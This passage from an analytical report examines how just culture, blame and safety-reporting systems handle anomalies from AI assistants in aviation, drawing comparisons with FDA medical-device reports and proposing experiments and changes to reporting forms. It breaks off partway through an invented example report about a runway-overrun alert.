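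| "commensurate with their experience and training" | Depends on whether a similar colleague might have distrusted the advice | Depends on whether a similar colleague might have trusted it |
| "gross negligence" | Unlikely for one considered refusal; possible if he dismissed every warning unread | Unlikely for one slip under pressure; possible if he never looked at the weather |
| "wilful violations" | Only if he knowingly broke a rule on following the advice | Only if he knowingly broke a rule on checking it |
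| "destructive acts" | No | No |

In both cases the controller seems to deserve protection if he was honestly trying to do his job. The definition doesn't depend on whether the advice was right, so an employer who applies it properly should treat the two accidents alike. The double bind therefore comes less from the definition's wording than from the fear that a manager, prosecutor or journalist will judge the controller by the outcome.

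The phrase "wilful violations" gives employers influence over who can be blamed, because they write the rules. Suppose an air traffic service requires controllers to check every AI recommendation against the weather display. A controller with fifteen aircraft on frequency may be unable to do this and still keep up. He would then be knowingly breaking a rule several times an hour, and his employer could blame any bad outcome on a wilful violation. A rule that he must normally follow the AI's advice would create the same risk whenever he didn't follow it.

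The definition of just culture also covers only punishment. A controller who escapes punishment may still lose colleagues' respect, spend months waiting for an investigation to end, or be named in a newspaper.

Kirwan notes that terms such as gross negligence and wilful violation imply intent and an understanding of right and wrong, and asks whether they could ever apply to AI. The question may matter less than it appears, because punishing software would achieve nothing. The "other persons" in the definition can include the engineer who approved an update and the manager who decided to introduce the assistant. Investigators can examine these people's decisions without deciding whether an AI system can be negligent.

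### Staff who never learned how the system fails

The phrase "commensurate with their experience and training" is hardest to apply to a controller whose employer never taught him how the assistant goes wrong. Baumgartner and Malakis (2023), both air traffic controllers, observe in *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence* that controllers receive no formal training in machine learning or its limitations. They doubt that most colleagues could understand terms such as "overfitting" without a lot of teaching, and they hold the organisation responsible for providing suitable training. If it doesn't, they argue, it will be hard to blame controllers for what they do with AI, because their actions will match the training they had.

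This reading protects the controller, but a prosecutor could read the same phrase differently. After years of handling thunderstorms, the controller can see that a heading leads into one without knowing anything about neural networks, so his experience could count against him if he followed the advice. Lack of AI training is a better defence when only someone with that training could spot the error, for example when the assistant's estimate looks normal but is based on traffic unlike any in its training data.

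Training can also weaken a person's protection from blame. If an employer gives everyone a one-hour online course about how AI makes mistakes, it can later say that a controller was warned, even though he still wouldn't know which recommendations to doubt. A fair investigator would ask whether the training covered the kind of failure that occurred and gave him practice in spotting it.

Experience with an AI system creates a similar problem for reporting. Suppose a controller reports in March that the assistant gives bad headings near storms that are breaking up. In June, on a busy shift, he follows one of these headings. His report shows that he knew about the weakness, while a colleague who never reported anything can say he didn't know. An employer would have to promise not to use earlier reports against the people who filed them, or its most conscientious reporters would have the most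 to lose.

### Change the definition or the rules around it?

Baumgartner and Malakis think just culture probably needs redefining for AI, mainly because it relies on the idea of an "honest mistake" and on a line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Neural networks are opaque, so Baumgartner and Malakis ask who is to blame when a controller receives a peculiar suggestion and something goes wrong. They also point out that "gross negligence" and the other exclusions are regulatory terms that don't come from the study of human performance. They don't propose a new wording.

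In *Artificial Intelligence and the Just Culture Principle* (2023), Federico Franchina, a professor of transport law at the University of Messina, would keep the just culture principle as it is and change how the law divides liability. He breaks the double bind into questions a court might face. If a controller ignored a correct suggestion, did he have a duty to follow it? What made the suggestion "correct", and did the AI apply the same standard as the controller? Can either side use the suggestion as evidence? If the controller followed a wrong suggestion, did he adequately understand how the AI works?

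Franchina expects that as operators delegate more tasks to AI, liability for damage will move from them towards the organisations that design, deploy and maintain it. But courts usually ask what a person intended, what they could foresee and what caused the harm, and these tests may not work for an opaque system. He proposes a sliding scale, in which courts would apply the usual tests when people supervise the AI or when it is transparent, and adapt them when it acts autonomously or lacks transparency. He rejects strict liability, under which someone pays regardless of fault.

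The scale seems fair at its ends, but the thunderstorm assistant falls in the middle. A person supervises it, which suggests the usual tests, but it is also opaque, which suggests different ones. Most early assistants will probably be both supervised and opaque, so courts would need to know which feature matters more. Franchina's proposal also concerns who pays or stands trial, so a controller could be safe from a damages claim and still fear discipline by his employer.

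There is a good case that the present definition is enough. It covers omissions and decisions as well as actions, it takes training into account, and it doesn't require anyone to explain the AI's reasoning before protecting the person who used it. Baumgartner and Malakis support this case when they use the existing wording to show that untrained controllers would be hard to blame. Investigators have also long had to judge people who relied on instruments whose inner workings they couldn't see.

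There seems to be no agreement on how to apply the definition. An employer could commit in writing to treating a reasonable decision to follow or reject AI advice the same way, whatever the outcome. It could include a few worked examples and negotiate them with unions before introducing the tool. Kirwan similarly recommends using simulated cases in "legal sandboxes" to test court arguments that protect people who made a reasonable judgement about AI advice. The employer's commitment would help a nervous controller more than a new sentence in a regulation, but only if the employer kept to it after a serious accident.

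Baumgartner, who coordinates work with European regulators for the international federation of controllers' associations, told an industry conference in Lisbon in May that just culture in a mixed human and AI environment "remains open" (IFATCA, 2026). He wants the industry to define liability before it certifies tools. He is speaking for people who could face the blame, but the order he proposes is sensible because it is easier to agree on fair treatment before there are victims.

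### Where European legal protection ends

In the European Union, Regulation 376/2014 gives reporters legal protection. Baumgartner, in *The canary in the coal mine*, a presentation on just culture, summarises the main provisions of its Article 16:

- **Proceedings:** authorities should not start proceedings solely because of a report.
- **Use of reports:** if disciplinary or administrative proceedings begin under national law, nobody may use information in occurrence reports against the reporter or the people mentioned in them.
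- **Employment:** employers may not disadvantage staff or contractors, for example by dismissing them or cutting their pay.

These protections don't cover gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and national law takes precedence over the protection from proceedings. The rule on using reports applies to disciplinary and administrative proceedings but not criminal ones, so whether a criminal court can use a controller's report against him depends largely on the country.

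Because of the word "solely", the law best protects people who report AI anomalies that caused no harm. If a controller rejects a bad heading and nothing happens, the authorities will probably learn about it only from his report. If passengers end up in hospital, the police and the press will know without any report, and a prosecutor can open a case on other evidence. A controller who keeps quiet about a strange recommendation for fear of prosecution therefore probably overestimates the risk, unless a similar event later ends in an accident and a criminal court looks at what he knew.

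Prosecutions over aviation incidents and accidents are rare, but people can still fear them if the consequences are serious enough. A pilot who flies to several countries may also not know which national law would apply. Countries can add their own rules. For example, CANSO's *The aviation and judicial sectors examine Just Culture* (2025) describes a conference in Las Palmas where people from aviation and the judiciary discussed new just culture provisions in Spain's Air Safety Act.

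Prosecutors have begun to discuss AI too. According to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Kick-off meeting of the European Network of Prosecutors on Aviation Cases* (2025), the network started in September 2025 at a Eurocontrol conference on just culture in Slovenia, where the Dutch aviation prosecutor Katja van Bijsterveldt spoke about just culture and the role of automation and AI. Such meetings don't bind any court, but a prosecutor who has heard how controllers use an AI assistant may be less likely to treat ignoring its recommendation as proof of negligence.

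### Kirwan's assessment of future assistants

In a 2024 study, Kirwan explored how AI assistants might affect safety culture more broadly. He used Eurocontrol's safety culture questionnaire, which has 48 items in eight groups and has been applied to air traffic services in more than 30 European countries. Staff normally complete it anonymously, but he could not survey them this way because the most advanced assistants he considered did not yet exist. These would take the initiative and negotiate with their users, as in the more autonomous "collaborative" part of EASA's Level 2.

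Three experts in safety culture and human–AI teaming instead assessed how such an assistant might affect each item. The most experienced, who had worked on over 30 surveys, made the first assessment. The other two reviewed it independently and raised questions, and then all three met to agree on the results.

| Expected impact | Aspects of safety culture |
|---|---|
| High | Just culture and reporting; colleagues' commitment to safety; risk handling |
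| Medium | Staff and equipment; procedures and training; communication and learning; collaboration and involvement |
| Low | Management commitment to safety |

The "high" rating for just culture and reporting means the experts thought an assistant could change reporting a great deal, for better or worse. Kirwan found roughly as many possible benefits as concerns.

A main concern is that staff will come to see safety as the AI's job. Aviation has spent decades teaching people that safety is everyone's responsibility. If an assistant seems to handle safety flawlessly, pilots may feel less need to look for hazards, and managers may pay less attention. Kirwan draws on research into "safety citizenship", the desire to keep oneself and others safe, which may weaken when people have an unclear safety role or little control over their work. Unlike a complacent user, someone who no longer feels responsible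 for safety might notice an anomaly but leave it for the system or its supplier to sort out.

Kirwan expects the risk that people will feel safety is somebody else's job to grow as AI systems become more autonomous. He saw no sign of this in early work on two less autonomous prototypes, the tower assistant and a cockpit assistant that helps a single pilot recover from a sudden shock. The pilot could switch the cockpit assistant off at any moment. However, these studies were small, and that feeling would probably take months of reliable service to develop.

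An AI assistant could make reporting easier. It could record what happened before and during an event, leaving the person to add their own account, and warn the next shift about anything unusual. Kirwan also suggested in 2023 that it could help make sure a crew listened to its junior members. A detailed record might ease the double bind by showing that bad advice had looked reasonable at the time, provided that staff didn't come to think the assistant was informing on them to management.

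Some practical evidence suggests that using AI can give people more to do for safety, rather than leaving it to the machine. Researchers hoped that machine learning would find patterns in an airport's incident data, but there were too few incidents and the data were too varied. When they showed the data to operational staff, the staff soon found a pattern that neither they nor the software had found alone. According to Kirwan, the researchers then put the data into interactive dashboards for staff to explore.

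Kirwan calls the results speculative. Three people can produce a useful list of possibilities, but they can't show how common any of them would be among pilots and controllers. All three worked on research projects about human–AI teaming, so they may share assumptions that a sceptical line pilot would question. They also started from one expert's assessment, which could have influenced the other two. Kirwan's 2023 paper reached a similar balance of six concerns and six benefits, but it isn't independent confirmation because it has the same author and used a 50-item version of the questionnaire.

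### The planned follow-up

Kirwan planned a stronger test in HAIKU, the European research project that developed the prototypes. About 50 pilots and controllers would work with AI assistants in simulations and then complete the safety culture questionnaire, with the option of interviews or focus groups. Their answers would be better informed than the experts' predictions, but a few simulator sessions couldn't reproduce the fear of a real prosecution.

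HAIKU ended on 31 August 2025, according to *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety* on TRIMIS, a European Commission site about transport research. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* covers the work up to February 2024 and mentions only initial safeguards for safety culture. The project's list of results, on a CORDIS page with the same title as the TRIMIS one, includes guidance on keeping people committed to safety, a final validation report, and Kirwan's 2023 and 2024 papers, but no separate paper on the 50-person survey. Any answers from the pilots and controllers may be in the guidance or the validation report. The three experts' ratings are therefore still predictions to check, and shouldn't count as evidence that AI has already changed reporting.

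### Is it easier to blame a machine?

AI could also reduce the fear of blame. A controller who follows a bad recommendation can say that the assistant was wrong, which is less embarrassing than saying that he chose a bad heading himself. This might make people more willing to report. The Dutch pilots seem to fit this pattern, since they often attributed their surprises to a system malfunction, but they were describing conventional automation and mostly harmless events.

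Experiments outside aviation suggest the opposite. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies in which about 1,800 people considered an error by a bank's lending team, such as discrimination against loan applicants. The team was either a person and an AI system or two people, and the scenarios gave no reason to think either member was more at fault. Participants rated the human member's responsibility on a 100-point scale, sometimes imagining themselves in that role.

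Participants consistently held the person more responsible when the teammate was an AI, by 7 to about 14 points. The difference was 7 to 10 points when they judged themselves, even though people usually try to shift blame away from themselves. This happened for a harmless-sounding filing error as well as for serious harm. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. Participants saw the AI as limited by its instructions and the person as freer to choose.

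That explanation fits the double bind well. Giving a controller the power to override an assistant is an important safeguard, but it may also lead him and everyone else to hold him responsible for not using it. The experiments can't show how large the effect would be in a control room, because participants imagined the error and had no job or licence to lose. Nyilasy and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people readily blamed AI, often when they judged it separately from any human teammate.

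The findings also qualify Kirwan's concern about responsibility. People may feel less responsible for safety while an assistant works well, but very responsible after something goes wrong. That would give them less reason to report small anomalies early on and more reason to fear reporting an accident.

Controllers who feel more responsible won't necessarily report less, since they may also feel obliged to warn others. The experiments didn't ask participants whether they would report the error. The evidence may be mixed because people find it easy to blame a machine for a harmless surprise, but take more of the blame themselves when someone has been harmed. If so, AI might make minor anomalies easier to report and serious events harder to describe honestly.

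## Are AI anomalies reported less often than other hazards?

No published study appears to have measured whether aviation staff report AI anomalies less often than other hazards. There also seems to be no published count of AI-related reports in the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) or the European Central Repository. Ziakkas and colleagues argue that staff may be reluctant to report AI anomalies, but they base this on theory and have no reporting figures. A low count alone would prove little, because it could have several causes besides reluctance.

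### What the databases record

Expert analysts code the reports in the ASRS database so that researchers can search them, according to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*. NASA's *ASRS Coding Form* (2024) has no code for AI. The closest are "Software and Automation", as a cause of the event, and "Human-Machine Interface", as a human factor. Analysts can record that a flight crew overrode the automation, but they have no code for a controller doing so. A report about the thunderstorm heading would probably get the same codes as a report about a confusing menu.

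A count by code would therefore find no AI reports, even if people had written about AI. A search of the reporters' own accounts would find more, but it would miss a controller who wrote "the tool" or used a product name. The searchable database also holds only a selection of reports. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives the usual intake as more than 10,000 reports a month and breaks it down by job, but not by technology. In February 2026, controllers sent 266 of the 8,846 reports. If one in a hundred of the controllers' reports had concerned AI, NASA would have received about three from them.

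The European repository is larger but no easier to search for reports about AI. It received more than 350,000 reports in 2024, according to EASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting in Support of Safety Intelligence* (2026), which gives no figure for AI. The European reporting portal has separate forms for air traffic services, flight operations, technical matters, aerodromes and general aviation, so reports about similar AI systems could arrive on five different forms. Staff then code each report, and EASA's *AI for Safety Data Management* describes using AI to do part of this coding. A model that learned from past coding might well put AI anomalies into existing categories.

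Researchers increasingly use AI to analyze safety reports, which is different from looking for reports about AI. For example, in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026) use language models to generate possible hazards from ASRS reports. They extract fields such as weather, flight phase and aircraft components from each report, but no field distinguishes between bad advice from an AI system and other software problems.

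### Four steps from an anomaly to a count

An AI anomaly has to pass several steps before it appears in a count:

Reports coded as AI = anomalies × share noticed × share judged a safety matter × share reported × share coded as AI

Each share applies only to the anomalies that passed the previous step. Suppose an AI assistant produces 1,000 anomalies in a year. Its users notice 60 per cent of them, which is 600, and consider 30 per cent of those a safety matter, which leaves 180. They report half of the 180, and analysts code 40 per cent of the resulting 90 reports as AI-related:

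1,000 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 36

These figures are invented, and quite different ones lead to the same total.

| Main reason for the low count | Anomalies | Noticed | Judged a safety matter | Reported | Coded as AI | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several reasons (the example above) | 1,000 | 60% | 30% | 50% | 40% | 36 |
| Few systems in use | 100 | 80% | 75% | 75% | 80% | 36 |
| Users miss the anomalies | 1,000 | 10% | 60% | 75% | 80% | 36 |
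| Users think they are only technical | 1,000 | 80% | 10% | 75% | 60% | 36 |
| Users are reluctant to report | 1,000 | 80% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 36 |
| Analysts don't code them as AI | 1,000 | 80% | 75% | 60% | 10% | 36 |

A safety manager who saw only the 36 reports couldn't tell these situations apart. If users are reluctant to report, they recognise 720 safety problems and leave 648 unreported. If few systems are in use, they recognise 60 and report 45, which is a good record.

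The claim by Ziakkas and colleagues involves two of these shares. Staff lower the share judged a safety matter when they see an anomaly as technical, and lower the share reported when they recognise a safety problem but do not report it. In the first example, users report half of the anomalies they consider safety matters, which may be as good as their record on other hazards, but only 15 per cent of all the anomalies they notice. Whether people report AI anomalies "less often" than other hazards therefore depends on which percentage a researcher compares.

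Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe a similar series of filters for public databases of AI incidents in all industries. They warn that the biases at each stage multiply, and point out that a raw incident count combines how dangerous a system is, how widely people use it and how readily they report its problems.

They propose estimating harm and use separately and comparing how each changes over time. This is sensible because a constant bias distorts a trend less than it distorts a total, but reporting habits are unlikely to stay constant while AI is new to aviation. If a training course persuaded controllers to treat 60 per cent of the anomalies they noticed as safety matters instead of 30 per cent, the count in the first example would double to 72 without any change in the AI. EASA would generally welcome such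 a rise, because it treats a high reporting rate as a sign of a mature safety culture, but a newspaper might misreport it as a doubling of AI errors.

An accident could have the same effect. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a study of US commercial aviation in which past accidents helped predict the number of later voluntary reports. The first serious accident involving an AI assistant might therefore prompt many reports of anomalies that people had ignored.

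A single report can also describe more than one anomaly. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public database for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but their estimate of the number of cases rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because a few entries each covered many cases. Similarly, a controller who writes "it does this whenever storms break up" may be describing dozens of bad headings in one report.

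### Five explanations for a low count

The simplest explanation is that aviation has few AI systems whose advice could surprise a pilot or controller. Many of the existing uses that Flight Safety Foundation lists are in safety offices, where an analyst who notices that an AI tool has mislabelled a report can correct the label. Cockpit assistants are at an earlier stage. Stanford Report's *Stanford researchers, Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (2026) describes engineers and US Air Force test pilots still evaluating one meant to help in emergencies. If low use is the main reason for a low count, reports should increase roughly in line with hours of use, and the number of reports per hour should be similar to that for other new tools.

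Official deployments don't account for all AI use, however, because people can consult a general-purpose chatbot without telling anyone. A newsletter from AOPA, the US association for private pilots and aircraft owners, describes an attempt to plan a flight with AI. The fuel calculations were good, but the plan included wrong radio frequencies and crossed several restricted areas in New Mexico. The writer found these errors by checking the plan manually and warned that they "could easily go unnoticed".

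If users miss most anomalies, a review of an assistant's past advice should turn up many bad recommendations that users followed without comment, and those users should be surprised when asked about them later. Experiments with planted errors suggest that this happens, but they can't show how often at work.

If reports were instead being misrouted, help desks and technical logs would contain many AI problems while the safety database contained few, and staff would talk about the problems freely if asked. Researchers could compare the two sets of records in an organisation that logs harmless AI errors separately, as in the air traffic example from Gaube and colleagues.

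Poor coding of reports is the easiest explanation to check. Rereading a sample of reports under "Software and Automation" would show how many concern AI and whether the existing codes distinguish between bad advice and ordinary faults.

If people are especially reluctant to report AI anomalies, we would expect them to describe, in confidence, anomalies that they recognised as dangerous and knew how to report but chose not to. We would also expect them to be more willing to report other hazards, since otherwise the problem is a poor reporting culture in general. Norman's estimates of underreporting can't settle this, because they combine each profession's reports on all subjects.

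Several of these explanations could be true at once. Low use and the lack of an AI code are well documented, and together they are enough to explain why nobody has published a count. Reluctance to report may also contribute, and nothing in the databases rules it out.

### What medical-device reports show

Medicine has used AI products for longer than aviation, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events, whereas reporting to ASRS is voluntary. The FDA also publishes a list of authorised AI devices, so researchers can at least match reports to products that contain AI.

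Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a sample of 823 AI devices. A system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with an app accounted for 594 of the reports. Babic and colleagues caution that these two products aren't necessarily worse than the others, because their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting and nobody knows how often people use each device.

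Reports on AI devices also left out more information than reports on medical devices in general.

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

AI may not be the cause of these gaps. The glucose monitor accounts for 29 per cent of the AI reports and is sold directly to consumers, who probably give less detail than hospital staff. It would be fairer to compare it with a conventional glucose monitor.

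A report about an AI device may not contain enough information to show whether the AI contributed to the problem. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports. The problem was potentially related to AI in 108 of them (25.2 per cent), and another 148 (34.5 per cent) contained too little information to judge. The true share could therefore be as high as about 60 per cent, or below 25 per cent if some of the potential cases had other causes. Aviation would probably have the same difficulty, because a controller can rarely tell whether odd advice came from the model or from the data it received.

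Counts also differ between studies. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events, roughly half as many as Babic and colleagues, in a somewhat smaller set of devices. All 489 came from 36 devices, or 5.2 per cent of those studied. The other devices may have been safe or hardly used, or their users may not have reported problems. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* explains that the international category for software problems covers both ordinary programs and AI systems, so coding does little to identify AI problems. ASRS similarly groups software and automation together.

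The controller's rejected heading is most like a near miss in which the user recognises the danger and steps in. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes a study of 266 safety events involving AI devices, of which only 4 per cent, or about 11 in six years, were near misses of this kind. Doctors and nurses surely catch more errors than that, but the rules don't require every one to be reported, so the figure is better evidence of what the reporting system collects than of what users notice.

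Babic and colleagues give a hypothetical example that fits aviation closely. Hospital doctors ignore an AI tool for deciding which patients to treat first because it doesn't help them. None of them reports a malfunction, because an unhelpful tool doesn't seem broken, so regulators never learn that it is useless. The doctors have solved their own problem, as the controller does when he gives the pilot a different heading, and they aren't afraid or reluctant to report the tool.

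As with traffic forecasts, some errors in medical AI show up only across many cases. In another example from Babic and colleagues, a device estimates that each of 100 patients has an 80 per cent chance of having a disease, but only 30 have it. Something is wrong with the device, but a single doctor might not see enough patients to notice. Better reporting habits would not solve this, because each user would have only one unremarkable event to report.

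Uncertainty about AI's role can also lead to extra reports. In one case, a heart scan analysis wrongly gave a patient a negative result, and the event entered the database as an injury. The manufacturer later found that a human analyst had made the mistake. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes a rising number of claims of patient injuries as manufacturers add AI to their products. Many of these claims are unconfirmed, and wider use or press attention could account for some of the increase. Still, they suggest that people don't always keep quiet about problems with AI.

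Comparing AI anomalies with other hazards is hard in medicine too, because official records miss most adverse events of every kind. According to *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*, more than 95 per cent of the adverse events documented in patients' medical records never reach the official safety records. If users reported only one in twenty AI errors, that rate would be alarming, but it would also be normal for a hospital. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* gives several reasons for poor reporting on medical devices in general, including two that aren't specific to AI, which are that staff don't connect the event with the device or don't know how to report it.

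Studies of medical AI often don't report the AI's errors or how doctors respond to its advice. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* reviewed 11 studies of AI tools in use. Three mentioned errors or malfunctions, and none stated how often doctors agreed with the AI or overrode it. Aviation trials could avoid this gap by recording every rejected recommendation from the start.

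The medical studies show fairly convincingly that a reporting system built for broken equipment collects poor information about AI. That probably applies to aviation, which also separates defects from other hazards. The studies don't show that users are less willing to report problems with AI, because none of them compares the problems users reported with all the problems they noticed.

### Do people report a machine's errors less than a person's?

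Researchers can make that comparison in an experiment because they know what went wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, 128 adults recruited online imagined receiving a restaurant bill with a mistake in their favour. Some read that the bill came from a waitress, and others that it came from an AI system. They rated how likely they were to take advantage of the mistake or point it out. Participants were less willing to report the AI's mistake, apparently because they felt less guilty about benefiting from it.

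The result only weakly supports the claim about reluctance. The diners would save money by keeping quiet, whereas a controller who doesn't report bad advice saves only time and trouble. Guilt may also work differently in a control room. A diner may worry that the waitress, but not a machine, will get into trouble over the missing money. But a controller who says nothing about a dangerous heading puts passengers at risk, whether the advice came from a colleague or from software.

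Loyalty to co-workers could even reverse the result. One of the stronger reasons the Turkish controllers gave for staying silent was that they did not want to expose co-workers' faults. They might therefore report a bad heading more readily if it came from an AI assistant than if it came from a colleague. An experiment that compared AI anomalies only with colleagues' errors could make AI anomalies look well reported, even if controllers report them less often than faults in ordinary software.

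### An experiment for aviation

A better test would compare all three sources. Working controllers would each handle a simulated shift in which recommendations appeared in a message window. One group would believe the messages came from a colleague planning traffic, another from conventional software with fixed rules, and a third from an AI system. The researchers would actually write all the messages, keeping the wording, timing and accuracy the same for each group. Most of the advice would be good, but a few messages would recommend something dangerous, such as a heading into a thunderstorm.

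The shift would also include a hazard unrelated to the advice, such as interference on a radio frequency, so that the researchers could measure how willing each controller was to report hazards in general. Afterwards, participants would have free time and could, as usual, file a safety report, contact technical support, do both or go home. The researchers shouldn't mention the bad advice until this period was over, because asking about it would tell participants that it was important.

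Each participant would then watch a replay and explain what they had noticed, whether they had thought it was a safety matter, and why they had or hadn't reported it. Safety analysts who didn't know the study's purpose would code the reports. The researchers could then measure each share in the calculation separately.

The results would distinguish between explanations that a simple count can't separate:

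- If controllers missed the AI's errors more often, the problem would begin with noticing.
- If they noticed the errors but contacted only technical support, misrouting would be the better explanation.
- If they recognised a safety problem and reported it less often than the same problem with conventional software, that would be good evidence of reluctance specific to AI.
- If they treated AI and conventional software alike, the older research on automation would probably apply without much change.

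Such a study would need far more people than most simulator trials. Suppose 50 per cent of the controllers who recognise the danger report it when it comes from conventional software, but only 35 per cent do when it comes from AI. Researchers would need about 170 such controllers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. They would need only about 40 per group to detect a drop from 50 to 20 per cent. The conflict-resolution trial, with eight controllers, was much too small to detect either difference.

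Written scenarios would be cheaper, and several hundred pilots or controllers could answer them online. Each person would read about one piece of bad advice, with its source chosen at random, and say what they would do next. The scenarios couldn't measure whether people notice errors, because the description would have to point out what went wrong. People may also overstate how much they would report. Researchers could first use the scenarios to test whether the source of the advice matters, then study the promising comparisons in the simulator.

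## Which changes to reporting programmes bring AI anomalies to light?

EASA's *Conversation Aviation* (2026), a safety magazine, includes a fictional case in which frontline staff raise a concern that doesn't clearly belong to any department. Operations considers it technical, engineering considers it operational, and the safety office finds it too poorly defined to act on. Although nobody opposes dealing with it, no department takes responsibility, and eventually people stop mentioning it. The case isn't about AI, but a concern about an odd recommendation from an AI assistant could easily be dropped in the same way.

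Airlines and air traffic services could change their reporting programmes at several points to prevent this. None seems to have published a before-and-after study of such a change for AI anomalies, so the evidence comes from older reporting programmes. Some of the changes are supported only by reasoning.

### Telling staff what to report

The easiest change is to add human–AI interaction to the list of what staff are asked to report. This could help with controllers who aren't afraid to report an odd heading, but who reject it without thinking of it as a safety matter. Ziakkas and colleagues propose a framework called FAIR³ (functionality, authority, information, responsibility and resilience). They expect that teaching it would encourage reporting by showing staff that these problems are legitimate safety concerns, but they haven't tested this. Staff learn what a reporting system is for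 from the reports they see, so expanding the list probably won't achieve much unless the organisation also publishes a few reports about AI, including one in which the system worked as designed.

The organisation also has to decide how odd something must be before it is reported, and the lowest useful threshold is that it was unexpected. The controller then doesn't have to show that the assistant was wrong or that anyone was in danger, and has no reason to wait until a pattern is certain. European law is compatible with this threshold. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines an occurrence as a safety-related event that endangers someone or that could do so "if not corrected or addressed". If the assistant suggests a heading into a thunderstorm, the event fits that definition even if the first controller rejects the heading, because the next one might accept it.

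A low threshold for reporting creates more work for analysts. If 200 controllers each reported two oddities a week, and each report took an analyst ten minutes to read and sort, reading and sorting alone would take about 67 hours a week, or nearly two full-time analysts.

Taking reports in two steps would reduce the burden on controllers. The controller would press a button to save the AI's advice, the traffic and the time, and add a sentence if not too busy. An analyst would ask for a full account only if the event looked serious or resembled others. EASA already recommends something similar for ordinary occurrences, advising organisations to submit a first report promptly and update it as they learn more. The analyst would have to call within a day or two, though, while the controller still remembers what he was thinking.

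### Does AI need a category of its own?

Nobody can count AI anomalies in the main databases, partly because the databases have no code for them. A separate AI category would fix that and show staff that their employer wants such reports.

The Flight Safety Foundation's report on the 2026 Brussels forum argues that AI should strengthen organisations' existing safety management rather than become "a separate safety discipline or a parallel 'AI safety system'". This reasoning also applies to a separate AI category for reports, but the forum didn't reject one. The passage is mainly about AI as a tool for safety staff, for example to analyse occurrences, and not about how to classify hazards that AI creates in a cockpit or control room. The Foundation also calls the report a discussion paper and states that its insights are not consensus positions.

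That reasoning is sound, because if AI reports went to a separate office, the people reading them would know more about models than about thunderstorms, workload or fatigue. They might also miss that pilots had reported the same confusion about an ordinary autopilot ten years earlier. The FAA's view that AI problems are usually human-factors or automation problems also supports keeping AI reports with the others.

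An exclusive category inside the existing system would have a milder version of this fault, because an analyst would have to file the report about the thunderstorm heading under AI, weather or human performance, when it concerns all three. With a tag, the report stays in the normal queue under its normal categories, and the analyst adds a label to mark it as an AI report. Researchers can then find and count every AI report without a second safety system, which satisfies both sides on most points. It would be hard to meet the Foundation's own call for common definitions and taxonomies without some such label.

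The form also needs a question that staff can see, because a tag visible only to analysts would not change what staff think is reportable. The question could ask whether any automated system gave advice or acted in a way they didn't expect. This would be better than asking "Was AI involved?", because users often don't know whether a product contains a learned model. The safety office can then use a list of the organisation's systems to add the AI tag. A second tag could record whether the person followed the advice, rejected it or noticed the problem only afterwards.

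In a presentation on safety data, EASA describes its coding of reports as labour-intensive at a time when reporting is increasing. Analysts can manage two short tags, but probably not twenty AI subcategories, which they would also apply inconsistently. An organisation could check its tags by having two analysts code the same fifty reports separately and comparing the results.

### What the form should ask

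A report that reads only "AI gave wrong advice" is almost useless because it describes an outcome without explaining it. EASA has the same complaint about entries such as "Procedure not followed" or "Human error" in ordinary reporting. It wants reports to cover the pressures on the person, the information they had or lacked, their assumptions, the alternatives they considered and why the decision made sense at the time.

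EASA illustrates the difference with several reports of unstable approaches at one airport. The early ones record only that the crew continued the approach. Later ones mention late descent clearances, conflicting speed instructions and reluctance to go around because of other traffic, so the airline can see that the problem isn't just crew decisions. The example isn't a trial of the extra questions, but it shows what they are for.

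For an AI anomaly, the form needs four more facts: what the system advised or did, what the person expected, what the person then did, and which software version was running. The anomaly is the gap between the first two. What the person did shows how close the anomaly came to causing harm, and engineers need the version to replay the event. The medical-device reports, which often lacked even the date, suggest that reporters won't supply such details unless the form makes it easy.

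Longer forms discourage people from reporting, and EASA has been shortening its own and filling in some details automatically. The system can supply the version, time and advice, so the reporter only has to describe what they expected and did. Some organisations also use AI to prompt reporters for missing context. The Flight Safety Foundation advises letting reporters review and change the AI's suggestions, and keeping the original report alongside any AI summary. Otherwise, the AI could replace a pilot's "I have no idea why it did that" with a statement about a sensor, and the report would no longer show that the pilot was confused.

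### A completed report

The example below is invented, but its technology and setting are plausible. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names runway overrun alerting as a possible first application of certified AI. EASA's magazine describes a study of 44 approach-path occurrences in which runways with an unusual layout, such as a threshold moved because of works, were one of two higher-risk scenarios.

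In the example, construction work has closed the first 600 metres of a runway, so aircraft must touch down beyond a temporary threshold. One arriving aircraft has a camera-based AI aid that predicts its touchdown point and warns the crew if that point is too far along the runway. The first officer is flying.

| Question | First officer's answer |
|---|---|
| What did the system advise or do? | Showed a "long landing" alert at about 400 feet |
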